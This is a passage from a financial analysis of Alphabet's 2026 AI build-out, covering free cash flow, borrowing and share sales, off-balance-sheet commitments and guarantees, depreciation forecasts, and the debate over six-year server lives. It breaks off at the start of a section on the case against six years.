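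Free cash flow in all three rows is far below the $73.3 billion of 2025. To break even for the year, Alphabet would need $68–78 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter, at least 29% more than a year earlier. Spending less than planned might not prevent a deficit. If Alphabet spent $51.4 billion again in the fourth quarter, its total for the year would be $183.3 billion, below the planned range. If operating cash flow also matched that of the fourth quarter of 2025, free cash flow for the year would still be −$3.8 billion.

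### What free cash flow leaves out

Even a profitable company will report negative free cash flow if it expands fast enough. After the October results, Gerut quoted the independent analyst Luke Lango, who wrote that Alphabet was funding its AI build-out with "shareholders' money instead of its own cash." Lango saw this as a funding problem, not a sign of weak demand. His statement about shareholders' money overstates the change, since operating cash flow covered 82% of capital spending in the third quarter and 96% over nine months.

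One way to estimate the cash the existing business generates before spending on expansion is to subtract only the cost of maintaining current capacity from operating cash flow. Depreciation is a common proxy for that cost. In the third quarter, operating cash flow of $42.3 billion less depreciation of $8.4 billion would leave a surplus of $33.9 billion.

That number is probably too generous. Depreciation reflects the prices of equipment bought in earlier years and excludes assets not yet in service. The number also assumes that Alphabet could stop expanding and keep its current business. If Search and Google Cloud would then lose customers to rivals with better AI, some of the spending that looks like growth is needed to keep existing customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much, so they cannot tell whether Alphabet could end the deficit by spending less without losing business.

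Stock-based pay, by contrast, makes free cash flow look higher. Alphabet pays employees partly in shares, deducts the shares' value from profit, and adds it back in the cash flow statement because no cash has gone out. Existing shareholders still bear a cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. Stock-based pay was $23.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting it lowers free cash flow from −$4.8 billion to −$28.1 billion.

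Alphabet does spend cash on some of this pay. When employees receive their shares, it typically holds some back and pays the employees' taxes in cash. Free cash flow excludes these payments because they count as financing. Alphabet's net payments related to stock awards were $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026, almost three times its free cash flow of $4.3 billion. Subtracting both these payments and the full value of the stock-based pay from free cash flow would count part of the cost twice, so a reader should subtract only one.

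Subtracting stock-based pay lowers free cash flow in every quarter but barely changes the trend. Third-quarter free cash flow would fall from $18.1 billion in 2025 to −$17.7 billion in 2026, a drop of $35.8 billion, compared with $33.5 billion without the adjustment.

The timing of payments can also make free cash flow look stronger in a given period. Alphabet's short-term liabilities for property and equipment rose by $7.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so suppliers were in effect financing part of the build-out for a few months. If Alphabet had kept that balance level by paying its bills sooner, free cash flow for the half-year would have been about −$3.0 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

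Despite these faults, free cash flow has an advantage over capital spending as a measure of Alphabet's AI costs, because it includes the money spent on a TPU whether the chip goes into Alphabet's own data center or into inventory for a customer. Free cash flow also excludes the paper gains on shares that inflated net income in the second quarter.

Free cash flow does not include the cash Alphabet spends on acquisitions and investments. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets, mostly on the cybersecurity company Wiz, and another $22.1 billion on stakes and other securities that do not trade on public markets. These purchases totaled about $55.7 billion, so Alphabet needed far more outside money in those six months than its small positive free cash flow suggests.

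## How Alphabet funds the gap, and what it has promised to pay later

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet raised about $100 billion from lenders and investors. In its June presentation for a share sale, Alphabet (2026) listed operating cash flow, debt and equity, in that order, as the sources of money for its investments. The amounts below come from the cash flow statement in the July filing, with some lines combined.

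| Money in, first half of 2026 | Amount | Money out, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $84.9 billion | Capital expenditure | $80.6 billion |
| New debt, less repayments | $51.0 billion | Acquisitions and intangible assets | $33.7 billion |
| New common shares | $30.5 billion | Stakes that do not trade publicly, less sales | $20.4 billion |
| New preferred shares | $19.1 billion | Payments related to employee stock awards | $12.1 billion |
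| Sale of interests in subsidiaries | $3.8 billion | Dividends | $5.2 billion |
| | | Other | $2.2 billion |
| | | Added to cash and marketable securities | $35.0 billion |

Operating cash flow still covered capital spending, so the outside money went mostly into acquisitions, stakes in other companies and a larger reserve. In the third quarter, when free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, Alphabet raised another $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, Rijo reported. The total is more than four times the deficit, so Alphabet is raising money well before it needs it.

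Over nine months, lenders and investors supplied about $142 billion, before any debt that Alphabet repaid in the third quarter. Operations supplied $127.1 billion.

### Debt in six currencies

Saran (2026), in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*, wrote that Alphabet's debt rose from $16 billion to $100 billion by July. The $16 billion probably dates from early 2025 or excludes some borrowing, because long-term debt had already reached $21.6 billion by September 2025. That figure and the latest one come from *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

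| Date | Long-term debt |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | $21.6 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | $46.5 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $98.2 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $125.1 billion |

Debt therefore grew almost sixfold in a year. Alphabet borrows mainly by selling notes, which pay a fixed yearly rate of interest, called the coupon, until it repays the principal. In the first half of 2026 it sold notes in six currencies:

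| Currency | Amount | Value at the end of June | Average coupon | Average time to repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Euro | €9.0 billion | $10.2 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Canadian dollar | C$8.5 billion | $6.0 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Swiss franc | CHF3.1 billion | $3.8 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
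| Japanese yen | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |

One of the sterling notes is not due until 2126. Long maturities mean Alphabet will not have to refinance much of this debt soon, but it will still owe the money long after it has replaced the servers it is buying now.

The notes in the table cost about $2.1 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 4.2%. Alphabet publishes only a range of coupons for most of its older notes. Using the middle of each range, interest on all the debt outstanding at the end of June comes to roughly $4 billion a year. If the $28.7 billion borrowed in the third quarter also costs 4.2%, annual interest would rise to a little over $5 billion, or about 3% of annualized third-quarter operating income.

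Alphabet's reported interest was higher than this method suggests. In the second quarter it charged $1.3 billion of interest against profit and added $0.4 billion to the cost of assets under construction, which will reduce profit later as depreciation. The combined yearly rate is $6.6 billion. Some of this may have been interest on legal claims, since Alphabet recognized the PriceRunner damages with accrued interest in the same quarter. Even so, Alphabet earned more interest in the first half ($2.8 billion) than it charged against profit ($1.8 billion).

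Lenders have become somewhat more nervous. On October 29, the day after the third-quarter results, the price of insuring Alphabet's debt against default for five years rose by as much as 5.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), to 84, according to ICE Data Services figures in 信報財經新聞. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost about $84,000 a year. In the same article, Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence, a data business separate from S&P's credit rating agency, said shareholders could make very large gains if the AI investments succeed, while bondholders would bear losses if things go badly. He said bondholders are therefore watching capital spending closely and want to know when AI revenue will lead to positive free cash flow.

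### The June share sale

Alphabet's June equity raise, which Gerut reported as $84.8 billion, included $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway and up to $40 billion from an arrangement for selling shares later. Alphabet had not used that arrangement by the end of June, so it received less than the full amount that month.

| Part of the package | Proceeds after costs | What investors get |
|---|---|---|
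| Public offering | $20.5 billion | 58 million common shares at about $353 each |
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway | $10.0 billion | 28 million common shares |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $19.0 billion | A 6.25% yearly dividend, then common shares in May 2029 |
| At-the-market program | Up to $40.0 billion, none by June 30 | Common shares at the market price |

The three completed sales brought in about $49.5 billion. Adding the full $40 billion brings the package to $89.5 billion, more than the $84.8 billion in Gerut's article. The lower figure may leave out extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, a common feature of such offerings.

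The preferred stock combines features of a bond and a share. Each preferred share costs $1,000 and pays $62.50 a year, in cash or common shares, until it converts automatically around May 15, 2029. Half of the preferred stock converts into Class A shares. If Class A shares trade below about $355 then, the holder gets 2.816 of them, worth less than $1,000. If they trade above about $444, the holder gets 2.252, worth more than $1,000. Between those prices, the holder gets shares worth about $1,000. The other half works the same way with Class C shares. Alphabet never has to repay the $19 billion in cash, but the dividends cost about $1.2 billion a year until conversion.

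Alphabet also paid banks $1.0 billion for capped calls, contracts that entitle it to receive some of its own shares when the preferred stock converts. If the share price has risen by then, the contracts limit the increase in the number of shares, up to a cap of roughly $530 a share.

An at-the-market program lets a company sell new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the market price. Alphabet said the proceeds were "primarily intended" to meet tax obligations on employees' stock awards. Those taxes account for most of the $12.1 billion of award-related payments in the table above. Alphabet did not present the program as funding for data centers, but paying these taxes with the proceeds frees an equal amount of cash for data centers.

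The $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter probably came from this program, since the public offering had closed in June. If so, up to $27.6 billion of the program remained at the end of September.

### What the new shares cost existing shareholders

Selling new shares dilutes existing shareholders because each share then represents a smaller part of the company. The estimate below compares the new shares with the 12,116 million outstanding at the end of March. Alphabet's Class A shares traded between $267.67 and $408.61 in the year to October 28, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). That price range implies a range for the number of shares sold in the third quarter.

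| Source of new shares | Number | Increase since March |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering and Berkshire Hathaway | 86 million | 0.7% |
| Third-quarter sales | 30–46 million | 0.3–0.4% |
| Conversion of preferred stock in 2029 | 44–54 million | 0.4% |
| Total | 160–187 million | 1.3–1.5% |

The total leaves out the capped calls, shares issued to employees and any further at-the-market sales.

This is a small dilution for about $62 billion. Common shares sold in June raised $30.5 billion of that, and the buyers' 0.7% of the company entitles them to about $1.1 billion of operating income a year at the third quarter's pace. Borrowing the same amount at 4.8%, the average coupon on the year's dollar notes, would have cost about $1.5 billion a year. But unlike interest on those notes, the new shareholders' portion grows with Alphabet's profits and has no end date.

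Alphabet may find the rest of the program more expensive. It sold the June shares at about $353, but the price fell to about $291 in late trading after the October results. Raising $10 billion would take about 34 million shares at $291, compared with about 28 million at $353.

### Buybacks, dividends and the reserve

Alphabet used to spend much of its spare cash buying back its own shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. The board has not withdrawn its authorization, and $69.5 billion of a $70 billion program from April 2025 was still available at the end of June. By stopping buybacks, Alphabet saved more cash in six months than the public offering raised.

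Alphabet's share count fell from 12,211 million at the end of 2024 to 12,088 million at the end of 2025, then rose to 12,230 million by June 2026.

Alphabet raised its dividend by 5% in April, to $0.22 a share each quarter. At the June share count, that costs about $10.8 billion a year, or $12 billion including preferred dividends. Because free cash flow has been negative since the second quarter, Alphabet is in effect paying its dividends from its reserve or with newly raised money. Cutting the dividend would save far less than stopping buybacks did.

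At the end of June, Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, almost twice as much as six months earlier. But Ashkenazi said on the July call that $87.1 billion of this was shares in listed companies. Their value can fall quickly, and selling a large stake can push down the share price and create a tax bill, so the remaining $155.4 billion is a better measure of what Alphabet can spend at short notice. That was $57 billion more than its long-term debt.

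Alphabet also held $131.5 billion of investments that do not trade publicly, which it does not count in its cash total. Its equity stakes as a whole, including those in SpaceX and Anthropic, lost $8.7 billion in value in the third quarter. The stakes are valuable, but Alphabet cannot rely on them to pay suppliers.

Alphabet can borrow up to $25 billion through commercial paper, which is debt that companies sell for days or months at a time. It had none outstanding in June. It also had $11.7 billion of credit lines, of which it had drawn $1.3 billion. In the July filing, Alphabet expected its cash, liquid securities and cash flows from "operations and financing activities" to be enough for at least 12 months. Those cash flows include money from more borrowing or share sales.

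### Purchase commitments: $924.4 billion

In addition to its debt, Alphabet has signed contracts for things it has not yet received, and most of these do not appear on its balance sheet or in current capital expenditure. Rijo reported that the third-quarter filing showed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that have not begun, and $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies.

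A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, and Alphabet owes the money only if the supplier delivers. Alphabet's commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, up almost $500 billion in three months, according to Bloomberg figures in Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026). They rose by another $113 billion in the third quarter.

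Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, gave the details. Contracts with more than a year to run make up $802.1 billion of the total, and the other $122.3 billion is mainly open purchase orders. Alphabet expects to pay $213.4 billion within 12 months. The long contracts cover several kinds of purchase, which will reach the accounts in different ways:

| What Alphabet has agreed to buy | Timing | Where the cost will appear |
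|---|---|---|
| Production capacity for servers and other infrastructure | Contracts run through 2032, with most payments by the end of 2031 | Capital expenditure, then depreciation |
| Components for products it sells, such as TPU systems | Same contracts | Inventory, then cost of revenues |
| Energy for data centers | 3 to 26 years, with obligations through 2054 | Mostly operating costs |
| Content licenses, such as video rights | Through 2031 | Operating costs |

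Supply contracts account for most of the $924.4 billion. In June, Alphabet said they made up the "significant majority" of the long contracts. Much of the total will therefore become capital expenditure, but outsiders cannot calculate how much because the supply contracts also cover products for sale.

The energy contracts generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less, and to pay substantial fees if it ends them early. Where the price or quantity can vary, the long-contract figure includes the maximum under the contract, according to Sean, so Alphabet could end up paying less. Alphabet said in its July filing that it did not estimate variable obligations beyond the minimum, so a change in method may explain part of the third-quarter increase.

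Companies also count commitments differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. Sean reported $454.5 billion of commitments at Meta, about half of Alphabet's total, but Meta counts only contracts it cannot cancel and generally uses minimum amounts when terms vary. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can usually cancel.

### Leases that have not begun: $130.5 billion

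Alphabet has signed leases, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, on which it will pay $130.5 billion over their full terms, up from $85.2 billion in June. The leases begin between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. They are not yet on Alphabet's balance sheet because the company adds a lease only once it can use the property.

Once a lease begins, its accounting depends on the type of lease. With an operating lease, Alphabet spreads the rent over the term as an operating cost, and the payments reduce operating cash flow. A finance lease is closer to buying a building with a loan. Alphabet records an asset and a debt, then charges depreciation and interest. Most of each payment repays the debt and counts as a financing cash flow.

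Those repayments appear in neither capital expenditure nor operating cash flow, so free cash flow excludes them. They came to only $0.8 billion in the first half of 2026, but they will grow if many of the new data center leases are finance leases. Alphabet could then add capacity by leasing instead of building, and its free cash flow would look better than its actual cash position.

In June, Alphabet signed a very short lease worth about $5.8 billion that was to begin in the third quarter. Leases this short never appear on the balance sheet. Unlike the $130.5 billion, this one affects operating costs almost immediately.

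### Backstops and guarantees: $98.5 billion

Developers need loans to build data centers, and lenders want to be sure that the tenant will pay rent for many years. Many AI companies are young or unprofitable, so Alphabet provides a backstop, which is a promise to pay their rent if they default. The developer can then borrow more cheaply.

*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) divides the $98.5 billion into three parts. The June amounts come from Alphabet's July filing.

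| Type of promise | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed backstops for data center tenants | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
| Future backstops, not yet signed | $24.1 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Guarantees mainly for power equipment | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Total | $75.5 billion | $98.5 billion |

The signed backstops last up to 15 years, and Alphabet's maximum exposure shrinks as tenants pay their rent. About $10 billion of the future backstops are for Crux AI, a computing venture with Blackstone in which Alphabet has a minority stake.

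Guarantees for power equipment account for two-thirds of the third-quarter increase. They help energy developers order equipment with long delivery times for projects that will supply Alphabet. The maximum potential payment under these guarantees was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Alphabet's annual report. If Alphabet has to pay, it may receive some of the equipment in return.

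Alphabet may never pay any of the $98.5 billion. If a data center tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the space itself, rent it to someone else or, under some conditions, make a payment to end the agreement. At the end of June, it valued its obligation under the signed backstops at $0.8 billion, or 1.9% of the most it could owe under them. Six months earlier, it was 0.4% of a smaller maximum, so the expected cost per dollar guaranteed had risen.

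Alphabet estimated these values with its own models, and several defaults could happen at once. AI companies are most likely to stop paying rent when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet and other possible tenants would least need the data centers it would be taking over. Alphabet warned more generally in *Item 1A Risk Factors* of its 2025 annual report that large, long-term agreements could increase its liabilities if the other party fails to perform.

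As of June, Alphabet had also promised to invest up to $20 billion in an unnamed private company if that company meets certain targets by 2030. This promise is separate from the backstops and capital expenditure.

### Why these totals do not add up to one debt

The three totals come to $1.15 trillion. Adding the $195–205 billion spending plan, for about $1.35 trillion, would count some spending twice. Part of the $213.4 billion due within 12 months of September falls in the fourth quarter of 2026, so it is already in the plan. Much of the rest will be capital spending for 2027. The combined figure would also mix capital spending with electricity bills, rent up to the 2050s and guarantees that Alphabet may never have to honor.

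After the first 12 months, $711 billion of the purchase commitments remains. If Alphabet paid this in equal amounts between October 2027 and the end of 2031, it would pay about $167 billion a year. This estimate is somewhat high because the energy contracts run much longer. Alphabet's operating cash flow over the latest four quarters was about $180 billion, after it had paid for that year's energy, content and inventory.

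Alphabet can probably afford these payments if its business keeps growing and customers pay for the TPU systems it builds. But it has less freedom to cut spending than its annual spending plans suggest. If demand for AI fell in 2028, Alphabet would still be contractually bound to buy equipment for several more years.

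## How the spending becomes depreciation

Apart from the cost of land, Alphabet will eventually deduct almost all of its capital spending from profit as depreciation. The timing depends on when each asset is ready for use and how long Alphabet expects it to last.

### The formula and Alphabet's useful lives

Alphabet uses the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

Yearly depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ useful life in years

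The residual value is what the company expects to get for the asset at the end of its useful life. If the $60,000 server from the earlier example could be sold for $6,000 after six years, the yearly charge would be $9,000 instead of $10,000. Alphabet's accounting policy gives no residual values, so the calculations below use zero. If the server is ready on October 1, its first calendar year includes only three months of depreciation, or $2,500.

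Alphabet gave these useful lives in its annual report for 2025:

| Type of asset | Useful life |
|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | Generally six years |
| Data center and office buildings | 7 to 40 years |
| Corporate and other assets | 2 to 25 years |
| Improvements to leased buildings | The remaining lease or the useful life, whichever is shorter |
| Land | No depreciation |

The six-year useful life assumed for servers matters most, and critics dispute whether AI servers will last that long. The range for buildings, seven to 40 years, is too wide to be much use by itself. Annual depreciation on $1 billion of construction is $143 million over seven years and $25 million over 40.

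The annual report allows a rough estimate of where in that range Alphabet's buildings fall. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of the technical infrastructure in service, or an average of about $104 billion during 2025. Spread evenly over six years, that would produce $17.3 billion of depreciation a year. Total depreciation in 2025 was $21.1 billion, which leaves $3.8 billion for about $130 billion of land, buildings, offices and other assets. At that rate, those assets would last 34 years on average. The true average is probably shorter, because some servers keep running after Alphabet has fully depreciated them. Servers may therefore account for less than $17.3 billion of the total, and the other assets for more than $3.8 billion.

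### When the charge starts

Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for its intended use, so Alphabet records the full yearly charge on a finished server even if it sits idle. It records no depreciation on unfinished servers or data centers, even if it has already paid for them. Accountants call these unfinished assets construction in progress, and Alphabet calls them "assets not yet in service."

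Alphabet does not depreciate land, because land does not wear out or become obsolete. The money it spends on land for data centers therefore reduces free cash flow but never becomes depreciation.

Assets not yet in service have grown much faster than assets in use. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the annual report, and the June figures come from Alphabet's second-quarter filing (Alphabet, 2026). The percentages are calculated from these figures.

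| Date | In service, at original cost | Not yet in service | Share of net property and equipment not yet in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | $199.8 billion | $50.6 billion | 30% |
| December 31, 2025 | $266.5 billion | $78.6 billion | 32% |
| June 30, 2026 | $304.3 billion | $122.8 billion | 38% |

In the first half of 2026, assets not yet in service grew by $44.2 billion, slightly more than technical infrastructure in use did. At the end of June, these assets equaled about 11 months of capital spending. But Alphabet had not yet paid for some of them, and if all $29.1 billion of its unpaid bills for property and equipment related to them, the total would represent a little over seven months of payments. These figures are averages across all types of asset. Servers probably enter service sooner and buildings later, since Alphabet tries to time chip deliveries for when a data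 center is ready.

The $122.8 billion will raise depreciation even if Alphabet buys no more servers. It would add $6.1 billion a year if it were all buildings with a 20-year life, and $20.5 billion a year if it were all servers and network equipment. The actual increase is between the two, less the share for any land, which isn't depreciated.

Some depreciation comes from assets that never appear in capital spending. For example, Alphabet acquired $5.1 billion of property and equipment when it bought Intersect, and it also depreciates data centers held on finance leases. The charge for finance-lease assets was $0.5 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $0.2 billion a year earlier. It is likely to grow as more of the leases Alphabet has signed begin.

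Depreciation also stops early when a company classifies assets as held for sale, so Alphabet no longer depreciates the $7.1 billion of GFiber property it reclassified in 2026. Depreciation growth rates for 2026 would otherwise be slightly higher.

### Reported depreciation since 2024

Depreciation grew by 38% in 2025 and has accelerated since:

| Period | Depreciation | Change from a year earlier | Capital expenditure | Change from a year earlier |
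|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2024 | $15.3 billion | | Just over $50 billion | |
| First half of 2025 | $9.5 billion | | $39.6 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | +41% | $24.0 billion | +83% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $6.0 billion | | $27.9 billion | +95% |
| Full year 2025 | $21.1 billion | +38% | $91.4 billion | |
| First half of 2026 | $13.6 billion | +43% | $80.6 billion | +103% |
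| Third quarter of 2026 | $8.4 billion | +49% | $51.4 billion | +114% |

Depreciation rose from an average of $4.7 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025 to $6.8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. Rijo reported the figures for the third quarter of 2026. Fourth-quarter depreciation is the full-year total less the first nine months, and the growth rates for the first half of 2026 are also calculated.

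Ashkenazi has repeatedly warned investors about this increase. On Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call, she said quarterly depreciation had risen by $1.6 billion from a year earlier, which implies it was about $4.0 billion in the third quarter of 2024. She expected growth to speed up slightly in the fourth quarter. On the February call, she forecast faster growth in the first quarter of 2026 and said the rate would "meaningfully increase for the full year."

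She was more candid about the difficulty at the Morgan Stanley conference in March. Comparing depreciation of $21 billion in 2025 with $15 billion in 2024, she said, "That's not a small number to offset." She added that depreciation would only grow, given what Alphabet had already spent (Alphabet, 2026).

The results so far match her February forecast. Depreciation in the first nine months of 2026 was $22.0 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. If fourth-quarter depreciation also grows 49%, the full-year total will be about $31 billion, up 47%. The total would be $30.3 billion even if depreciation did not increase from the third quarter to the fourth.

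A new US accounting standard should give outsiders a better view of where this expense falls. It will require companies to break down the main expense lines of the income statement in their notes. The standard applies to Alphabet from its 2027 annual report, although the company may adopt it sooner.

### Why depreciation grows more slowly than spending

Depreciation covers everything in service, including servers bought in years when Alphabet spent much less, so doubling a year's purchases does not double the assets in use. At the end of 2025, the technical infrastructure in service had cost $203.7 billion, 44% more than a year earlier, and depreciation for 2025 rose by a similar percentage.

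Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for capital assets in the third quarter of 2026. With the mix of assets in the next example, those purchases would add about $1.7 billion to depreciation each quarter once they are all in service. That is a fifth of the depreciation Alphabet reported for the third quarter.

Construction time adds to the delay. A server that Alphabet pays for in September may enter service in December, and a data center might take a year or more. Late in a building boom, a company can report very high spending but only moderate depreciation, because many of its new assets are not ready and most of the assets in use predate the boom.

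Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from 4.3 times depreciation in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.1 times a year later.

### What $200 billion of spending adds

The following example estimates the yearly depreciation on $200 billion, the middle of Alphabet's range for 2026. It assumes that all the money goes into technical infrastructure, that none of it buys land, and that the assets have no residual value.

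| Type of asset | Cost | Assumed life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $120 billion | 6 years | $20.0 billion |
| Networking equipment | $20 billion | 6 years | $3.3 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $60 billion | 20 years | $3.0 billion |
| Total | $200 billion | | $26.3 billion |

The $120 billion for servers comes from applying Ashkenazi's 60% figure to the whole plan, as S&P Global also did. Alphabet does not say how the other 40% divides between buildings and networking, so the $60 billion for buildings and $20 billion for networking are assumptions. Moving $10 billion from buildings to networking would raise the yearly depreciation total by $1.2 billion.

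The 20-year life is also an assumption, reflecting a mix of long-lasting buildings and power or cooling equipment that wears out sooner. With the 34-year average estimated above, yearly depreciation on the buildings would be $1.8 billion instead of $3.0 billion. Total depreciation would still be about $25 billion a year, because servers and networking equipment account for almost 90% of it.

The same proportions give annual depreciation of $25.7 billion if Alphabet spends $195 billion and $27.0 billion if it spends $205 billion. Uncertainty about total spending therefore affects the estimate less than uncertainty about what Alphabet buys and how long those assets last.

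After six years, the servers and networking equipment would be fully depreciated and the yearly charge would drop to $3.0 billion. In practice, Alphabet would have bought replacements by then.

Depreciation in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $33.5 billion a year, which already included depreciation on some of the equipment bought in 2026. Adding the full $26.3 billion would count that depreciation twice and give too high a total, almost $60 billion. The yearly rate had risen by about $9 billion since the fourth quarter of 2025, partly because of purchases made in 2026 and partly because of earlier ones.

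Older equipment also drops out of the depreciation total after six years, even if Alphabet keeps using it. The equipment dropping out from 2026 to 2028 mostly dates from the early 2020s, when Alphabet spent far less, so the reduction is small compared with the additions.

The $60 billion total also excludes depreciation on some assets that Alphabet paid for in 2025 or earlier, because they were still under construction in the third quarter of 2026. Neither the $33.5 billion nor the $26.3 billion includes it. A forecast has to track each year's purchases separately.

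### Depreciation in 2027 and 2028

A simple model of depreciation assumes that each year's spending adds nothing in the same year and its full annual charge from the next January. This is roughly what would happen if assets entered use six months after payment, on average. Every $100 billion of spending adds $13.2 billion to annual depreciation, as in the example above. Each year, $2.5 billion of annual depreciation ends as older equipment becomes fully depreciated. That is about the annual charge for half of Alphabet's 2022 capital spending, depreciated over six years.

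The model's estimates for 2025 and 2026 are fairly accurate, though low in both years. For 2026, it starts with the $21.1 billion of depreciation in 2025, adds $12.0 billion for that year's purchases and subtracts $2.5 billion. This gives $30.6 billion, close to the $31 billion estimated from the first nine months. For 2025, it gives about $19.5 billion, compared with the $21.1 billion Alphabet reported.

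The table starts from depreciation of $31 billion in 2026 and compares two levels of spending for 2027. In the first, Alphabet spends $200 billion again. The second uses Deutsche Bank's forecast of about $325 billion, which is closer to Ashkenazi's statement that spending will increase significantly. The "slower" rows assume that a quarter of each year's new depreciation starts a year later, for example because of construction delays.

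| Case | Spending in 2027 | Depreciation in 2027 | Depreciation in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | $200 billion | $55 billion | $79 billion |
| Flat spending, slower | $200 billion | $48 billion | $72 billion |
| Higher spending | $325 billion | $55 billion | $95 billion |
| Higher spending, slower | $325 billion | $48 billion | $84 billion |

Depreciation would rise by 55–77% in 2027, faster than in 2026, even if Alphabet's spending stopped growing. By 2028, depreciation would be at least twice its 2026 level in every row.

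Depreciation in 2027 is the same at both levels of spending because the model starts depreciating each year's purchases the following year. In reality, servers bought early in 2027 could be in use by the summer, so higher spending would raise that year's depreciation somewhat. But most of the increase in 2027 depreciation will come from purchases Alphabet will have made by the end of 2026.

Cutting spending would therefore lower depreciation only slowly. If Alphabet halved its capital spending to $100 billion in 2027, depreciation in the model without delays would still rise from $55 billion to about $66 billion in 2028. To keep depreciation at $55 billion, Alphabet could spend only about $19 billion in 2027, less than it spent in the third quarter of 2025.

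Spending in 2028 would mostly affect depreciation in 2029 and later years. If Alphabet kept spending $200 billion a year, annual depreciation on those purchases would reach $158 billion once six years' worth were in service, including $140 billion for servers and networking equipment. After that, new equipment would roughly replace equipment that had been fully depreciated, and only the buildings would continue to add to the total.

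The model leaves out new finance leases and the interest that Alphabet adds to the cost of assets under construction. That interest was $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $0.2 billion a year earlier. The leases and interest would both raise depreciation, while land purchases or a larger share of long-lived buildings would lower it.

Analysts often forecast depreciation and amortization together (D&A), so their forecasts are not directly comparable with the table. Amortization spreads the cost of intangible assets, such as patents and customer relationships, as depreciation does for equipment. The intangible assets that came with Wiz alone will add about $1 billion a year, based on the values and useful lives in Alphabet's July filing. Forecasts also depend heavily on how much an analyst expects Alphabet to spend. In this model, each additional $50 billion of spending in 2027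 adds $6.6 billion to depreciation in 2028.

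## Whether AI servers last six years

Alphabet depreciates AI servers over six years, but some critics think they will lose their value long before then. The best known of these critics is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis.

People in this dispute often mean different things by a server's life. Its physical life ends when it breaks down and is not worth repairing. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when a newer machine could make better use of the same space and electricity. Its useful life, in the accounts, is the company's estimate of how long it will use the server. A server might run for nine years and be worth running for seven, while its owner depreciates it over six. The six-year estimate is too long only if the company stops using the server sooner.

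### Server lives at Alphabet and its competitors

Alphabet used to depreciate servers over three years. It extended the period to four years in January 2021 and to six in January 2023. The 2023 change, which also covered some network equipment, cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion and added $3.0 billion to net income, about 4% of the total. In *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, Elder used the $3 billion to show how much useful-life estimates matter. Alphabet says it regularly reviews the six-year estimate, considering technological obsolescence and how it plans to use the equipment.

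The Amazon and Meta figures below, and Microsoft's current range, come from Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*.

| Company | Server life in the latest annual report | Latest change to server lives | Effect on net income in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Four to six years, January 2023 | +$3.0 billion |
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some servers | Six to five years for some equipment, January 2025 | −$1.0 billion |
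| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | To 5.5 years for most equipment, January 2025 | +$2.6 billion |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six years, July 2022 | +$3.0 billion |

Amazon is the only one of the four whose latest change shortened server lives. It extended them from five years to six in 2024, then went back to five for some of its equipment a year later, citing faster technology development, particularly in AI. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Amazon expected the reversal to lower its 2025 operating income by $700 million. The extra depreciation came to $1.4 billion, perhaps because Amazon bought more of the affected equipment during the year.

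Meta reassessed how long it expected to use its servers and lengthened their estimated lives on the same day that Amazon shortened some of its own. Microsoft said it lengthened its estimates in 2022 because better software and technology let it run servers more efficiently for longer.

Critics see the different useful lives that Amazon and Meta assign to servers as evidence that managers can pick whichever life suits their profits. Cooper (2026) replied in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that useful life describes a company's plans for an asset, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same machine. Amazon rents servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta uses its servers for its own products. Alphabet does both, so neither is a perfect comparison.

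In July 2026, Microsoft also extended the useful lives of its buildings, including data centers and offices, from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and expected use. It expected little benefit to operating income in the first year. The change also means that many future data center leases will count as operating leases, which Microsoft excludes from capital spending. Its capital spending forecast for 2026 therefore fell to about $175 billion, although its investment plans were the same.

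### The case against six years

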